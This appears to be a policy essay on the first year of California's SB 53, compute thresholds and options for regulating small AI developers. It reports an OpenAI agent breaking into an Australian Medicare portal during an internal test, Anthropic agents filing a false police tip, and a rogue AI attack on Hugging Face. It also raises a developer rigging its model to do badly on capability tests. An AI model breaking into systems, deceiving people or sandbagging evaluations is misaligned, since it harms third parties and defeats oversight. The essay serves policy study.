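There is little public evidence that California's SB 53 has made large developers' models safer in its first year, and the exemptions for small firms don't seem to be the reason. One of the year's best-documented incidents involved one of the world's largest developers, which apparently had no legal duty to report it.

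### SB 53's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer, Jon Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence. Developers choose how to manage their risks and disclose the evidence for those choices, and public bodies then check their claims. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step but argues that California needs stronger evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state agency that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but also have a stake in it.

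It is hard to say how much of what developers have published is due to the law, because the largest ones were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The clearest change is that these frameworks are now binding. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules, and transparency still holds developers to their safety commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether developers keep those commitments and has to rely on whistleblowers, news reports and the attorney general's suspicions.

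A binding promise also needs specific wording to be useful. Almost any test would satisfy a promise to "assess serious cyber risks before release", whereas an outsider could check a promise not to release a model that completes more than two of ten named attacks. Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice that California still has to make, and there seems to be no public comparison of how specific the frameworks became in 2026.

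Even less is public about incident reports. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public-records laws, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services will instead publish an anonymised summary each year. The first is due in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers reported or how late the reports were.

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It is too early to judge whether these powers change what developers do, because four months is a short time to complete an investigation and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

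### The Medicare incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare health scheme. OpenAI was running an internal test and had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Documents that the Australian government later gave to parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, date most of what followed:

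| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff notice the email |
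| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

The agent got in on 18 June, US time, 84 days before the email. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six incident reports. The Medicare case wasn't among them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, although the framework allows slower publication when an incident affects a third party.

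The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. The incident is still a useful test of disclosure because the victim hadn't noticed it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to establish more facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

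SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Medicare agent incident. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists what counts as a critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. The agent injured nobody, and it got round the Australian government's blocks, not OpenAI's.

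Other laws don't seem to have applied either. The EU's reporting duty covers incidents that cause serious harm, such as a death or major disruption to critical infrastructure. No US federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026). Australia was only considering a duty to report AI-related cyber incidents, and officials told their minister that the breach had no regulatory implications.

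Australia's deputy prime minister said the intrusion itself "definitely" raised the question of whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. After a first look, government sources thought a violation was unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites the Australian broadcaster ABC.

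If SB 53 had covered the incident and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by 15 August. But developers send these reports to the state rather than the victim, and California keeps them confidential, so a timely report to California might not have helped Services Australia.

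### The exemption wasn't the problem

SB 53 does not require developers to report many near misses. During the bill's passage, legislators made some kinds of incident reportable only if they actually cause harm, according to the California State Assembly analysis. This spared developers some paperwork. The law also did not cover the better-known attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers this a mistake.

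California could close this gap without extending the law to small developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the year's best-known incidents, are far above every threshold. Small developers may have had incidents too, but looked for them less carefully or attracted less attention.

The 15-day reporting period also starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never checks its agents' activity has nothing to report. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models for break-ins of this kind during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

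A monitoring duty based on the number of agent runs could suit small firms better than a fixed programme. OpenAI said in October that its review of past incidents was costing more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 GPUs. At that rate, a month costs over $15 million, more than many start-ups earn in a year. But OpenAI was searching the records of billions of agent runs. If the cost is proportional to the number of runs, a company with a thousandth as many would pay about $500 a day, plus the cost of building the monitoring software.

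### Publishing a document and reducing a risk

SB 53 already required OpenAI to have a safety framework in June, when the agent entered the portal. The breach shows that a developer can meet its publishing duties and still lose control of an agent. It doesn't show that the framework failed, because the frameworks SB 53 requires deal with catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

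OpenAI changed its behaviour later in the year. It notified more than 100 organisations about incidents, and Kwon said the share of its computing power spent on making models behave as intended had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". These changes came after public attacks, angry governments and talk of prosecution, so SB 53 may have had little to do with them. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* reports that Anthropic also voluntarily disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about a murder case to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that notification was "not optional", although its safety accord with the companies is voluntary.

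Evidence that SB 53 reduced risk would include a developer delaying or changing a model because of a commitment the law had made binding. A fall in incidents per million agent runs would also be evidence, particularly if it was larger at developers the law covers than at others. The state's confidential reports might eventually provide some of this evidence, but a published framework alone does not.

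California has begun to move from disclosure to outside assessment. Newsom has signed two laws, described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 creates a framework for independent assessors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On 18 September, Newsom also ordered state agencies to consider adding loss-of-control incidents, like the Hugging Face attack, to the incidents that must be reported.

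The recommendations that followed on 18 November go much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for "all AI companies", require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an emergency shutdown. If legislators took "all" literally, small firms would lose their exemption, but these are only proposals, and the eventual bill might keep SB 53's thresholds.

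### How capabilities get cheaper

There is a harder objection to exempting small firms, which is that they will eventually be able to build models as dangerous as those the law was written for. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts money into computing operations and improves with better chips, while f_a converts those operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

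These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also increase the performance that a given budget buys, which the paper calls the performance effect. Developers that spend heavily therefore reach a new capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually individuals, by which time the leading developers usually have something better.

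For a law with a compute threshold, what matters is how long a capability stays above the line. If it first takes C operations, the threshold is L, and better algorithms divide the required computing by g each year, it drops below the threshold after

years = ln(C ÷ L) ÷ ln(g)

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed to reproduce it falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), roughly the rate that Scharre's estimate implies, developers could reproduce it below California's 10^26 threshold after about 2.1 years and below the EU's 10^25 threshold after about 4.2 years.

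It could happen sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that distillation, or training on another model's answers, can produce a model of comparable ability with much less computing. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computing during use could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. But the gains from extra computing during use run out, and a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, might make little use of 100,000 times as much.

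Some models with dangerous capabilities may never take enough compute to train to reach the threshold. Pilz and colleagues point to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

When a capability comes to require less training compute, legislators can lower the compute threshold to keep covering it, but the law then also applies to small developers, most of whose models are harmless. If they leave the threshold unchanged, the law misses models that reach the capability with less compute. Even a fixed threshold could strain regulators as more models cross it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

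### What a head start is good for

Pilz and colleagues still see value in regulating the frontier. If the biggest spenders usually discover dangerous capabilities first, a law that covers only them can give everyone else a warning before those capabilities spread. Governments could use that time to fix vulnerable software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or restrict laboratory equipment. The leading developers could use their better models for defence, for example by finding security flaws before attackers with weaker models do.

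The reply works only if somebody uses the interval well, and the interval may be short. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months. An 84-day delay, as in the Medicare case, would use up between a third and two-thirds of that time. A law that relies on early warning therefore needs fast and fairly complete reports from the largest developers, and SB 53 has been weakest in this area.

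A head start also helps less in some fields than in others. A security team can patch a flaw once it knows about it, but a better protein model may not help anyone find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to limit the spread of capabilities that give attackers this kind of advantage, and of models that nobody can control. They also warn that publishing a model's parameters ends the head start immediately, because nobody can take back the copies.

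A law that exempts small firms can therefore give early warning of new dangers if large developers report promptly, but it can't stop a known capability from spreading to the firms it exempts.

### Should compute still draw the line?

Some critics think compute was a poor guide to risk from the beginning. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that no government has justified setting its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than another number. Better data and training methods increasingly make up for size. She notes that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters.

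Her examples are a stronger argument against fixed thresholds than against using compute as a measure. Llama 3 was newer than Falcon, and Meta trained it on about four times as much text. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters but took only about five times as much computing to train. The comparison mostly shows that a newer model needs less computing to reach the same performance, as Pilz and colleagues would predict.

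Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as one regulatory tool among several. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but they can't test its capabilities until it exists. Regulators can therefore use compute to pick out the few models worth a closer look, then use capability tests to determine which need stricter treatment. Heim and Koessler call the debate over which kind of threshold is better "misguided", because the two serve different purposes. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, even though some small models beat some large ones.

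Both sides agree that compute thresholds should be updated. Hooker would replace fixed numbers with a threshold that adjusts each year to the models actually released, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Heim and Koessler see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms. A company that trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, using methods three times as efficient as those of the reference year, would count as having used 9 × 10^25. This would keep a given capability covered as it takes fewer operations to reach, but it would also bring smaller developers under the law.

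Developers have an interest in how this debate turns out. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy briefing based on Hooker's essay, comes from a company that trains its own models and could fall above or below a new threshold. The briefing's technical points don't depend on that interest, but its advice on where to direct scrutiny might.

### A 30-person company under five remedies

Suppose a company with 30 employees and $15 million in yearly revenue releases an open-weight model that matches last year's frontier models. The company used distillation and needed only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $10 million at the chip rental prices assumed earlier. SB 53 doesn't apply to the company, and in Europe it has only the basic duties for open-source models.

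The table compares five ways of dealing with such a company. All the amounts are illustrative.

| Remedy | What the company does | Cost to the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity threshold of $500 million in revenue | Nothing | $0 | The capability spreads without any check |
| Capability trigger | Tests the model to find out whether the law applies | $80,000 with shared tests, $400,000 with its own; $1 million more if the law applies | Tests miss dangers, and harmless developers pay for them too |
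| Duties that grow with size | Publishes a short report and names a contact for incidents | $50,000 | A small company can release a dangerous model |
| Publicly funded evaluation | Submits the model and waits four weeks | Up to $580,000 in wages | Government may lack testers |
| Recognition of foreign audits | Has one audit instead of three | $150,000 instead of $450,000 | Developers may choose the most lenient auditor |

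The entity threshold costs the company least, and it makes sense for duties that are mostly paperwork. But revenue is a poor guide to the danger of an open-weight model, because a company that earns $15 million can release a model that millions of people download.

Under a capability trigger, regulators assess a model's danger directly, as the EU can already do for models below its compute threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* suggests that this power could cover a distilled model, so the company might end up in the stricter class despite its small training run. If that added $1 million to its compliance costs, the increase would equal nearly 7 per cent of its revenue. The company would also have a reason to make its model do badly on the test, so an outsider should run it.

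Duties that grow with company size match the burden to what a company can afford, but not necessarily to the risk. Some duties also make no sense for open-weight models, however small the company. California's November recommendations would have developers keep a way to shut their models down. A company that releases open weights can stop offering downloads, but it can't switch off copies on other people's computers. A strict shutdown duty that applied to every developer could therefore amount to a ban on releasing open weights.

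Even if public funding covers the testing fee, the company still has to wait for the tests. With 30 employees who cost $250,000 each a year, it spends about $144,000 a week on staff, so a four-week queue could cost it more than paying for the tests itself. The cost would be lower if staff had other work to do while they waited. Testing all 165 models in Kumar and Manning's forecast at $400,000 each would cost the government $66 million, so money is probably not its main obstacle. Finding qualified people could be harder, since Hooker reported a severe shortage of technical staff with AI experience in government.

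Recognising foreign audits helps a developer only if the law requires it to have an audit, and current laws don't require one of a company like this. Recognition would be more useful to a medium-sized developer that sells in California, Illinois and Europe. Regulators could reduce the risk of lenient auditors by recognising only those that meet a common standard, perhaps starting with the independence rules that California is writing for its register.

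A combination would probably work better than any one of these. Legislators could exempt small firms from the framework and audit duties, but ask any developer planning to release the weights of a highly capable model to submit it for a short, free test of a few dangerous capabilities. They could use a compute threshold lower than today's to decide which models to test, as Heim and Koessler's approach suggests, and also include models distilled from frontier ones. A two-week deadline for the evaluator would limit the developer's cost to about $290,000 in wages.

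If the government could forbid a model's release after testing it, the test would amount to a licence, and small developers could face delays like those faced by small medical device makers. Without that power, the test would only provide a warning, though even two weeks' warning would let software companies fix some flaws. Neither version would cover a foreign developer that published an equally capable model without submitting it for testing, so governments would still have to build defences against models they had no chance to test.
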